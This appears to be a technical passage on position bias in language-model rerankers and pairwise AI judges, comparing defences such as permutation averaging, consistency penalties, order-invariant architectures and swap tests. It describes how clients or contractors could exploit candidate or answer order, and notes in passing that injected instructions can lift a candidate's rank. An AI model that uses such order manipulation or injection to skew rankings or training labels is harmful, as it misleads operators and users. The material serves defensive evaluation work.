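Training a model on lists in many different orders did little to make it ignore order in the film experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Promo@5 fell only from 12.0% to 11.7%, which is one target fewer out of 300. Ranking quality improved, with nDCG@10 rising from 0.829 to 0.849. To calculate nDCG@10, a tester divides the value of each relevant item in the top ten by log₂(1 + its rank), adds up the results, and divides by the highest total possible. A list with one relevant item scores 1 if that item is first and 0.5 if it is third.

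The lack of protection probably has two causes. The ordinary training lists already had relevant films at random positions, so there was little false connection between position and relevance to unlearn. Also, the ranking loss, the error that training tries to reduce, compares only candidates with different relevance labels. It therefore does not penalise swaps between two irrelevant films when the input order changes, but an attacker can use such a swap to promote one of them.

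Results from Qiao and colleagues also suggest that random shuffling isn't enough. They compared rerankers on ten search test sets, first in the retriever's order and then with the passages shuffled:

| Reranker | Training | nDCG@10, retriever's order | nDCG@10, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No protection against position bias | 0.516 | 0.498 |
| RankZephyr | Randomly shuffled lists | 0.511 | 0.498 |
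| DebiasFirst | Balanced positions and a reweighted loss | 0.524 | 0.520 |

DebiasFirst shuffles each training list, divides it into groups and rotates the groups, so that every passage appears in several parts of the list. It also gives more weight to training examples that require movements an existing reranker rarely makes. If that reranker often keeps the first passage at the top but seldom moves the 18th there, examples that require moving the 18th to the top count for more.

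To find these weights, the researchers had the existing reranker rank 3,000 lists, each shuffled ten ways. Training then took about seven hours on four A100 graphics processors. After training, shuffling lowered average quality much less, but this average doesn't measure how often a client could find a lucky order.

### Penalising disagreement between orders

A consistency penalty trains the model directly on the problem an attacker exploits. The training program runs the same list in several orders, matches the scores back to the candidates, and adds a penalty when the scores differ. Zhang and colleagues used

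total loss = ranking loss + λ × penalty

penalty = 1/(P − 1) × sum of KL(p₁ ‖ pⱼ) for j = 2 to P

where P is the number of orders and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each p is a set of positive shares that add up to 1, calculated from the candidates' scores under one order. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of shares is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum of p(c) × ln[p(c)/q(c)] over all candidates c

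Suppose the model gives three hotels shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one order, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 in another. The penalty is 0.6 × ln 2 + 0.3 × ln ½ + 0, or about 0.21. If the first two hotels have the same relevance label, the ranking loss is the same whichever one ranks higher, but the penalty still pushes the model to give each hotel the same share in both orders.

The researchers used two orders and λ = 1. Training therefore processes each list twice, but the finished ranker runs only once per request. The penalty cut promo@5 from 12.0% to 0.7% on films, from 29.7% to 4.7% on fashion and from 48.0% to 6.7% on books. On books, Kendall's tau rose from 0.563 to 0.912.

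The remaining successes show that the model can still use order information, and it might do so more on lists unlike those in training. A ranker can also reduce the penalty to zero by giving every candidate the same score in every order, which would make it useless. The ranking loss discourages this, but if λ is too high, the ranker may become stable by failing to distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

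In *Make Large Language Model a Better Ranker*, Chao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied an earlier form of this penalty to a model that writes out its ranking. On films, their method reached an nDCG@10 of 0.693 and took 0.25 seconds per list. Averaging five runs of a model without the method reached 0.703 but took 1.38 seconds. They compared the two on quality and speed but not stability. Some of the method's gain may come from a new ranking loss they added at the same time.

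### Removing order from the calculation

An order-invariant ranker is built so that the order can't affect the scores. InvariRank, the design from *One Pass, Any Order*, does this for a causal language model that ranks items for a user. In an ordinary causal reranker, a candidate's score depends on four things:

score = f(user's history, candidate's text, earlier candidates, position)

InvariRank removes the last two:

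score = g(user's history, candidate's text)

Suppose the instruction and history fill the first 500 tokens, film A has 10 tokens and film B has 12. An ordinary model numbers A's tokens 501 to 510 and B's 511 to 522, and B's tokens can use information from A's. InvariRank numbers both films from 501, so each is the same distance from the history. It also changes the attention mask, which sets which tokens can use information from which others, so that each film's tokens can use only the history and the earlier tokens of the same film. Swapping A and B therefore doesn't change either film's calculation.

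Zhang and colleagues tested each change separately on films:

| Version | promo@5 | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reranker | 12.0% | 0.829 |
| Shared positions only | 9.0% | 0.769 |
| Changed mask only | 7.0% | 0.783 |
| Both | 0.0% | 0.784 |

Either change alone still lets order affect the ranking, which is enough for an attacker to exploit. If the films only share positions, later films still draw information from earlier ones, and if only the mask is changed, a film listed later is still further from the history. The last two rows also suggest that an operator who has already changed the mask can share the positions without lowering quality.

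In the original InvariRank experiments, shared positions alone worked much worse. Tau was 0.539, compared with 0.886 for an ordinary reranker with the same training, and ranking quality collapsed. It's unclear why the two studies differ so much, but *Set-LLM* gives an example of how shared positions can confuse a model. If "Paris is great" and "London is awful" share position numbers and all their tokens can exchange information, the model can't determine which adjective belongs to which city. Separating the candidates with the mask solves this problem too.

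Scoring candidates separately has other security benefits. A client can't change one product's score by replacing its rivals, which removes one way to get a new result from a nearly identical request. The operator can also split a long list into batches without giving any candidate an advantage. But injected instructions can still raise the score of the candidate that contains them.

The main drawback is that the model can't compare candidates. If a traveller asks for the cheapest hotel with a pool, the model can see one hotel's price but not whether another is cheaper. During training, the ranking loss compares the candidates' scores, so the model can learn that low prices are generally good. It still can't find the cheapest hotel on a particular list, so the program has to compare the prices.

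### Comparing candidates without an order

*Set-LLM* removes the effect of order but still allows some comparison between options. Its options also share position numbers and can't exchange information directly. But information can pass both ways between the question's tokens and each option's tokens, so each option receives information about the others through the question, in the same way whatever the order.

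The researchers built the design in steps and tested each version of the small model Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In the last column, a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order.

| Version | Average accuracy | Correct in every order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| No position codes | 35.7% | 14.8% |
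| Two-way attention, ordinary position codes | 57.6% | 27.5% |
| Two-way attention, no position codes | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Two-way attention, shared positions | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Full Set-LLM | 57.8% | 57.8% |

Causal attention still reveals the order after the position codes are removed. Removing both makes the model order-invariant, but it then also ignores word order within a sentence. Letting the options share positions restores most of the accuracy, and separating the options restores the rest.

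The full design matched or beat the ordinary model's average accuracy on all four question sets. With five base models, it had higher average accuracy in 18 of 20 tests. But each question had only a few options and one right answer, so the results don't show how well the design would rank 25 products. The researchers also had to remove the options' numbers, which imply an order.

### Two-way encoders

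An encoder that reads text in both directions might be a simpler solution. The T5 reranker that Zhang and colleagues trained had a promo@5 of 5.7% on films, compared with 12.0% for the causal model. It also had the best ranking quality in their comparison, at 0.876. However, the encoder may not explain these results, because the T5 reranker differed from the causal model in other ways and had four times as many training steps.

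The *Set-LLM* experiment is a cleaner test of two-way attention because it kept the base model the same. With ordinary position codes, accuracy still fell from 57.6% to 27.5% when the model had to be right in every order. Two-way attention alone is therefore not a reliable defence, although a model trained with it from the start might do better than one adapted later.

The T5 result is still encouraging for operators because it suggests that a well-trained encoder can rank better than a causal model and be harder to exploit. Combining such an encoder with averaging over several orders might reduce the remaining risk, but nobody in these studies tested this.

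### Scoring candidates one at a time

Pointwise scoring is the simplest way to guarantee that reordering the candidates cannot change the ranking, provided the program breaks ties without using the submitted order. In the film experiment, it reduced promo@5 to zero but had an nDCG@10 of 0.763, the lowest of the main methods.

The model still put 15.7% of the irrelevant targets in the top five, the same share as the order-invariant ranker. These are errors in judging content, which no reordering defence can remove.

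Pointwise scoring needs one call per candidate, and each call must include the user's history. With 500 tokens of history and 25 films of ten tokens each, it processes 12,750 tokens, compared with 750 for InvariRank. The calls can run in parallel, and storing the calculations for the shared history can avoid much of the repetition.

Pointwise methods often calculate scores from the model's output probabilities, but Yin and colleagues point out that some proprietary models don't provide these. An operator can instead ask for a written score, such as a number from 0 to 100, but should check how often candidates tie and whether scores from separate prompts are comparable.

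### What the protection costs

The cost in ranking quality depends on the catalogue. These are the results of Zhang and colleagues for the reranker built on Llama-3.2-3B:

| Catalogue | Method | nDCG@10 | Change in quality | promo@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Ordinary | 0.829 | – | 12.0% |
| Films | Consistency penalty | 0.777 | −6% | 0.7% |
| Films | Order-invariant | 0.784 | −5% | 0.0% |
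| Fashion | Ordinary | 0.449 | – | 29.7% |
| Fashion | Consistency penalty | 0.424 | −6% | 4.7% |
| Fashion | Order-invariant | 0.424 | −6% | 0.3% |
| Books | Ordinary | 0.618 | – | 48.0% |
| Books | Consistency penalty | 0.552 | −11% | 6.7% |
| Books | Order-invariant | 0.510 | −17% | 0.0% |

For films and fashion, the order-invariant ranker is the better choice if the operator can build it, because it gave more protection than the ranker trained with the penalty, at about the same quality. On books, the penalty kept more quality but left some targets open to promotion. The researchers report only one penalty strength, λ, so a different value might give a better balance.

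The original InvariRank study found smaller losses. With the same base model, nDCG@10 fell by 4% on films, from 0.849 to 0.817, and by 6% on books, from 0.411 to 0.387. With Mistral-7B, it fell by 2% on films and 10% on books. The loss was larger on books in both studies, but its size varied too much to predict the loss on another catalogue.

Zhang and colleagues placed the relevant items at random, so these losses probably don't come from giving up useful position information. One possible cause is that the model can no longer compare candidates with each other. Another is that 500 training steps were too few to adapt a base model that had learned to work with ordinary attention and positions. In the *Set-LLM* experiment, extra training on general instructions raised accuracy on science questions from 57.8% to 65.0% for the order-invariant model, but only from 55.2% to 56.3% for the ordinary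 model. Longer training might therefore recover some of the lost ranking quality.

Averaging, by contrast, slightly improved the ranking on films. An operator with few requests may prefer to pay for the extra runs, while one with many has more reason to accept a small loss of quality or spend more on training.

### Which method to choose

| Operator | Recommended method | Not enough by itself | How to verify it |
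|---|---|---|---|
| Has API access only | Secret shuffling with averaging, or pointwise scoring if its quality is good enough | An instruction to ignore order | Attack the complete service with as many retries as a client gets, and repeat after model updates |
| Can fine-tune the model | A consistency penalty, with averaging if too much risk remains | Training on shuffled lists | Compare tau, promo@k and nDCG@10 before and after training, on new lists from each catalogue |
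| Can change the architecture | Shared positions and a mask that separates candidates | Either change alone, or two-way attention alone | Check that each candidate's score stays the same in every order, then test the production system |

An operator with API access should test averaging and pointwise scoring on the same lists. If pointwise scoring ranks almost as well, it is the better choice because it guarantees that candidate order can't affect the scores. The operator then only has to check that the surrounding program doesn't make the ranking depend on order again.

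An operator who fine-tunes the model should choose λ on one set of lists and run the final attack on another. The attack should also use new orders because, as Du found, stability on a few orders is weak evidence of how a particular list will behave on others. A flat exposure curve is also not enough to show that the ranker ignores order, as Bito and colleagues found when they tested a calibrated method.

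With a changed architecture, the operator can test the calculation directly by recording each candidate's score, reshuffling the list and comparing each candidate's new score with the old one. The scores can still differ slightly, because a new order can change the sequence of calculations and therefore the rounding. *Set-LLM* reports no inconsistencies when its models ran at 32-bit precision, which is slower than the 16-bit precision common in production. Rounding may also explain why one of the 300 fashion targets still got through in the order-invariant ranker.

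If the scores match at 32-bit precision but differ in production, the operator can measure whether the differences ever change a ranking. Large differences at 32 bits suggest a mistake in the mask or the position numbers.

The operator should run the same test on the program around the model, because labels and tie-breaking rules can make the ranking depend on order again. If the program cuts off prompts that are too long, the candidates at the end lose their text, and a client can exploit this by putting a rival there. The operator should include lists that exceed the limit in the test, and either shorten every candidate by the same rule or split the list into batches.

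## Position bias in AI judges that compare two answers

Language models also grade the work of other language models. A program shows a model a question and two answers, and asks which answer is better. Developers use these AI judges to compare chatbots, pick the best of several drafts and produce training data. Such a judge is a ranker with only two candidates, so most of the tools for rankers carry over:

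| For a ranker | For a judge |
|---|---|
| Input position | Slot (first or second) |
| Shuffling the list | Swapping the two answers |
| Kendall's tau | Flip rate |
| Permutation averaging | Judging both orders and combining the results |
| Pointwise scoring | Scoring each answer in its own prompt |

A swap test puts the same question to the judge twice, with the two answers exchanged. If the judge picks the same slot both times, its preferred answer has changed. The flip rate, F, is the share of swap tests in which this happens. Two rankings of two candidates are either identical, with a tau of 1, or reversed, with a tau of −1, so

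average tau = 1 − 2F

A flip rate of 25% corresponds to a tau of 0.5. At 50%, tau is 0, the value to expect from two unrelated rankings.

Two papers from 2023 made the problem widely known. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues documented it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Wang, Li and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that the order of the answers could change how chatbots ranked. The judges in these early studies mostly favoured the first answer, but newer judges differ in which position they favour.

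### What the percentages count

Published rates of position bias in judges vary widely, partly because studies count different things. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from The Guardian, giving six pairs of summaries per article and 1,200 in all. Each of four judges saw every pair in both orders and had to name a winner. Depending on the judge, the choice flipped with the order in 24% to 53% of the 1,200 pairs.

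*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25.3% of 1,120 pairs, Qwen-3-4B on 44.4% and Llama3-8B on 76.2%. The judges could also call a tie, and a pair counted as inconsistent if a judge called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other, even though the judge hadn't picked the same slot twice. The 76.2% is therefore not strictly a flip rate and isn't comparable with the 53%.

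Random variation can inflate either measure. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, checked for it by rerunning 100 pairs in the same order. None of their four small open judges changed a verdict, whereas swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 verdicts, depending on the judge. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), however, two judges at temperature zero gave mixed verdicts on about 21% and 7.5% of items even though nothing changed between runs. A swap test therefore needs repeats of one order alongside the swaps, as a ranking audit does.

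The flip rate also depends on the answers. Shaik and colleagues' judges flipped on 32% to 50% of pairs from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions, but on only 17% to 38% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. Feng and colleagues varied the difficulty on purpose. Their easy set had answers from six models of very different ability, while a single model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote all the answers in the hard set. All thirteen judges were less consistent on the hard set:

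| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy set | Inconsistent pairs, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

People were also inconsistent, at rates of 14.5% on the easy set and 33.2% on the hard one. Different people saw the two orders, so these rates include ordinary disagreement between readers.

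A judge that passes the swap test can still be wrong. When Shaik and colleagues' judges picked the same winner in both orders, that winner matched the reference answer only 60% to 69% of the time. A low flip rate shows that a judge's choices don't depend on the order of the answers, but the judge may consistently prefer the longer or more confidently worded one.

### Which slot judges favour

In the summary experiment, the favoured slot depended on whether Zarei and colleagues put the article before or after the two summaries in the prompt. The table shows how often each judge picked the same slot twice.

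| Judge | Article comes | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | After | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Before | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% |
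| GPT-OSS-120b | After | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% |

In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, which was the first slot when the article came first and the second when it came last. The margin in the last row is only one percentage point. Neither layout was better for all the judges. Moving the article to the end cut DeepSeek's flip rate by about 20 percentage points but raised GPT-5-mini's by about the same amount.

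Some judges have a much more one-sided preference. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, ran swap tests on pairs of news summaries and sorted the pairs on which the order changed the verdict:

| Judge | Order-sensitive pairs | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

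Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot in both orders in 87% of its 908 order-sensitive pairs. This is not its flip rate, because the 908 exclude every pair on which the verdict held. The published table doesn't give the total number of pairs tested. If the table covers the 1,000 pairs of the main experiment, the flip rate would be about 80%.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues also estimated how much a summary's position shifts each judge's log-odds of choosing it. If ties are excluded, their estimates imply that Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose the second of two equally good summaries about 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 55%.

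GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot in both of these experiments, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it picked the first answer more than half the time on 21 of 29 questions. That sample is small, and counting first-slot wins reveals a bias only if the better answers are split evenly between the slots. Still, an operator can't tell which slot a judge favours from the model's name, and has to run a swap test with its own prompt.

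### A worked example

A simple formula shows what a slot preference does to a single comparison. Suppose answer A is slightly worse than answer B. Write q for the difference in quality and b for the bonus that the judge gives the first slot, both in log-odds. Then

chance that A wins when listed first = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q + b)))

chance that A wins when listed second = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q − b)))

With q = −0.4 and b = 1.0, A wins 65% of the time when it comes first and 20% when it comes second. Without the bonus, it would win 40% of the time.

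The average of 65% and 20% is 42%, slightly too close to an even split. Averaging the log-odds instead gives the unbiased result, because the bonus cancels:

[(q + b) + (q − b)] / 2 = q = −0.4, which is 40%

The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds matters more when the bias is strong. With a slot effect as large as the one Zhang, Meng and colleagues estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5, A would win 0.6% of the time in one slot and 98.7% in the other. Averaging these probabilities gives 49.6%, which almost erases B's advantage, while averaging the log-odds still gives 40%. But averaging the log-odds works only if the slot adds the same amount to them in both orders and the probabilities are accurate even when very close to 0 or 1.

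A flip rate needs a control because random verdicts also produce flips. Suppose the judge draws each verdict at random with the probabilities given by the same formula. It picks the first slot in both orders in 52% of swap tests and the second slot in both orders in 7%, for a flip rate of 59%. A judge with no slot preference (b = 0) would still have a flip rate of 48%, with 24% for each slot. Most of the 59% could therefore come from randomness.

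The gap between the two slots is more informative, at 45 percentage points for the biased judge and zero for the unbiased one. An operator should report each slot separately, as Zarei and colleagues did. But a gap of zero, like a flat exposure curve, doesn't prove that order has no effect.

### When the two orders disagree

An operator who has each pair judged in both orders needs a rule for pairs where the two verdicts conflict. The next table applies the common rules to the worked example, again with verdicts drawn at random. A tie counts as half a win.

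| Rule | Calls per pair | Average score of the worse answer | Pairs left without a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answer always first | 1 | 65% | None |
| One random order | 1 | 42% | None |
| Both orders, disagreement is a tie | 2 | 42% | 59% |
| Both orders, coin toss on disagreement | 2 | 42% | None |
| Both orders, drop disagreements | 2 | 31% | 59% |
| Both orders, average the log-odds | 2 | 40% | None |

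Calling the judge once with the two answers in random order, like shuffling a list once, favours neither answer on average, but each verdict still depends partly on which order was drawn. This is often good enough for comparing two chatbots over thousands of questions, where the effect of order averages out, but not for choosing between two particular answers.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide, recommends recording a tie when the judge's verdicts in the two orders disagree. In this example, that rule gives the same average score as using one random order, with about 60% less variance, but slight preferences disappear. If the judge always gives its more likely verdict instead of drawing one at random, it picks the first slot in both orders, and every comparison like this one ends in a tie.

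*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which presents a method for choosing the best of several solutions, picks a winner at random when the judge's verdicts in the two orders disagree. If the judge has to name a winner, and an answer wins with probability p₁ in one order and p₂ in the other, its overall chance of winning is (p₁ + p₂)/2. A single call in random order gives the same chance with half as many calls. The paper's method also lets the judge state no preference, so the match there is only approximate. The second call shows which pairs are sensitive to order, but the random choice discards that information.

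Dropping pairs where the judge's verdict changes when the answers are swapped produces cleaner labels, because the remaining verdicts favour the better answer more often. It also removes most of the close cases, so the remaining pairs no longer represent the original set. A chatbot that wins often but narrowly could lose much of its lead.

Averaging a judge's probabilities keeps slight preferences that are lost when only its verdicts are counted. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, and showed the judge every pair in both orders. When they asked for a preference without reasoning, using probabilities instead of verdicts raised accuracy from 58.9% to 68.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 89.7% to 90.5% for GPT-4o.

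A judge's probabilities contain less information when it writes out its reasoning before answering. On the same task, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities was 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. After reasoning, the model puts almost all its probability on one verdict, so averaging probabilities is nearly the same as averaging verdicts.

### Letting the judge call a tie

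Letting the judge answer "equal" should reduce position bias if position decides the choice when two answers are hard to separate. A forced choice also hides information. Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove that an even split of forced verdicts could mean either that each answer is clearly better in half the comparisons or that most comparisons are ties.

Zarei and colleagues found that adding an "equal" option by itself often made judges less consistent. They counted a pair as a disagreement if the judge picked the same slot in both orders or answered "equal" in only one. By this count, disagreement rose in six of eight combinations of judge and layout. They then tried a longer procedure in which the judge wrote an analysis of the summaries before comparing them on four criteria, including fluency and informativeness. The table shows the results for the layout with the article first.

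| Judge | Forced choice: disagreement | Forced choice: same winner | With "equal": disagreement | With "equal": same winner | "Equal" and analysis: disagreement | "Equal" and analysis: same winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 72.0% | 37.7% | 57.1% | 36.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 72.9% | 39.2% | 48.2% | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | 74.8% | 38.6% | 53.3% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
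| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 46.8% | 69.8% | 30.2% | 18.1% | 23.2% |

With GPT-5-mini, the "equal" option reduced real flips from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs. But on another 26.4% of pairs, the judge answered "equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. DeepSeek used the option on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its disagreement rose by more than 16 points, so just having the option in the prompt changed its other choices.

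The longer procedure cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same four criteria without the analysis or the "equal" option. Most of the consistent verdicts were ties. Across all judges and layouts, 51% to 67% of comparisons ended as "equal" in both orders, and only 9% to 29% had the same winner twice. When the article came first, GPT-4o-mini's two verdicts still disagreed more often than under the plain forced choice.

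These ties may be correct, since the summaries were similar and all about a tenth of the article's length, but the experiment can't show whether they are without human ratings. An operator who needs winners, for example to produce training labels, would pay for several extra calls and lose most of the labels.

Another option is to split and align the answers. A program divides both answers into matching parts and puts each part next to its counterpart, so the judge compares two short passages at a time. This could help with long answers that cover the same points in the same order. But one part still comes first in every comparison, so the operator still has to run the swap test. The program may also match the wrong parts when the answers have different structures.

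### Training a judge on swapped pairs

Developers who train their own judge can show it pairs in random order, so that it doesn't learn to treat an answer's position as a sign of quality. A stronger version includes every pair twice, once in each order, with the same answer labelled as better both times. This doubles the training data but adds no computation when the finished judge runs.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) shuffled the answers while training a judge that first writes a list of criteria and then applies it. They tested the judge with the answers in their original order, all reversed, and in random order. Averaged over six benchmarks, the gap between its best and worst accuracy was 1.3 percentage points, compared with 22.1 points for RRM-7B, an existing judge of similar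 size.

Shuffling probably doesn't explain the whole difference. An earlier judge that also used written criteria, but without the reinforcement learning, had a gap of only 2.5 points. Similar accuracy in both orders doesn't guarantee a low flip rate, because a judge can get different questions right in each order.

Fine-tuning a model to judge doesn't reliably make it more consistent. On Feng and colleagues' hard set, fine-tuning lowered inconsistency from 57.3% to 44.0% for Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 68.7% to 75.7% for JudgeLRM-3B. A developer could also apply the consistency penalty used for rerankers to the two orders of each pair.

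Judges that run on open weights may be able to skip some of the second calls. Shaik and colleagues recorded a judge's internal activity just before its first verdict and trained a simple classifier to predict whether swapping the answers would change that verdict. Given one pair whose verdict flips and one whose verdict doesn't, the classifier gave the first a higher risk of flipping 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. It did about as well on a second dataset without retraining.

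An operator could then run the second order only for risky pairs. The researchers didn't test how many calls this would save or how many flips it would miss. At 62%, the prediction is only modestly better than guessing, so this approach makes sense only for judges on which the classifier works well.

### How slot order enters AI feedback

In AI feedback, a judge's choices become training labels for another model. A program collects two answers to the same question, the judge picks one, and training makes that model more likely to write answers like the winner. The developer's program normally decides which answer comes first.

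Developers have guarded against position bias in judges that compare two answers for years. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early comparison of AI feedback with human feedback, showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. It found that position bias was especially common in smaller judges.

Xu and colleagues used two other rules. When training directly on pairs of answers, they kept only the pairs for which the judge chose the same winner in both orders. For reinforcement learning, they compared each new answer with a reference answer from the same model and gave the new answer half a point for each order in which it won. An answer that wins in only one order therefore gets half a point, the same as a tie.

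The first rule can discard many labels, because AI feedback often compares two answers from one model. Feng and colleagues built their hard set to resemble this case, and the thirteen judges were inconsistent on 25% to 57% of its pairs. The discarded labels are mostly for pairs of answers close in quality, which may be the most useful pairs for training a nearly finished model.

A fixed order is much more harmful than a random one. Suppose a developer compares answers from an old and a new model, always listing the new model's answer first. With the slot bonus of 1.0 from the worked example, the new model would win 73% of comparisons between equally good answers. More data would only make that wrong figure more precise, and training on these results would favour whatever traits distinguish the new model. If its answers were slightly worse, as A was, they would still win 65% of the time, so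 training would favour the worse answers.

If the order were randomised, the equal answers would each win half the time. The slightly worse answer would win 42% of the time, compared with 40% without bias, so the labels would favour the better answer on average, but with more noise and a slightly weaker signal.

Yu (2026) proves a version of this in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* for a training method that learns only from comparisons. If the presentation order doesn't depend on what the model did, position bias adds variance but doesn't change the average direction of training. Yu also tested the method on a simulated lunar lander, where the final score was 262 with clean comparison labels. When about 25% of the labels were wrong, the score was 250 if the errors came from position bias and 70 if they were random. The labels came from a formula rather than a language model, so these scores are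 weak evidence of the size of the effect in AI feedback.

The low score with random errors also shows that noise can do harm. A version of the method with an extra trained network scored about 260 in all three cases, so the damage depends on the training method as well as the labels.

Xu and colleagues tested RRM-7B as a judge on a benchmark of instruction following. It was right 75.8% of the time with the answers in one fixed order and 29.6% with the reverse. In random order it scored 51.0%, about the same as guessing. A developer who tested only the favourable order would have greatly overestimated the judge's accuracy on this task.

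Someone who controls the order of the answers, such as a contractor that supplies answer pairs for labelling, could exploit this bias by always putting their own model's answers in the favoured slot. In the worked example, this would raise the win rate of the contractor's slightly worse answers from 42% to 65%. With a judge as one-sided as Claude Haiku 4.5, equally good answers would win about 99% of the time instead of 50%. These are inferences from the measured biases, and none of the experiments included a contributor trying to gain from the order.

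The developer can prevent this by assigning the slots itself, using random numbers the contributor can't see, or by judging each pair in both orders. If the labels arrive ready-made, the developer needs a record of which answer was in which slot for each label. It can then check whether one source's answers were always in the same slot and rejudge a sample with the answers swapped.

### Where judges and rankers differ

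A pair has only two orders, so a swap test covers both. If a judge always gives the same verdict for a given prompt, running both orders and combining the verdicts symmetrically removes the effect of order completely. A contributor then can't get a better result by resubmitting the same pair. A list of 25 candidates has far too many orders to try, so averaging over some of them can only reduce the effect.

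Neighbours also matter less when the judge compares only two answers. In a long list, a candidate's rank can depend on which rival comes just before it. In a pair, each candidate has only one rival, and a swap covers both possible orders. The rest of the prompt still has an effect, as the results with the article before and after the summaries show, so a swap test should have the exact layout used in production.

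Position bias can also cause problems when an operator ranks a list by combining many pairwise verdicts. Zarei and colleagues looked at 800 sets of three summaries. Depending on the judge and layout, only 117 to 365 of these sets had the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. Almost all of those sets gave a consistent ranking, and at most 1.7% had circular verdicts, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For most of the 800 sets, though, the judge had too few stable preferences to rank the three summaries.

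The team that runs an evaluation usually writes the program that orders the two answers, so fewer outside parties can influence the order than with a ranker, whose list sellers, platforms and clients can all affect. A bad order is therefore more likely to be an oversight, such as a script that always lists the newest model first, than an attack. The same team may also want the newest model to win, so anyone relying on its results should ask for the swap test and the slot order as well as the win rate.
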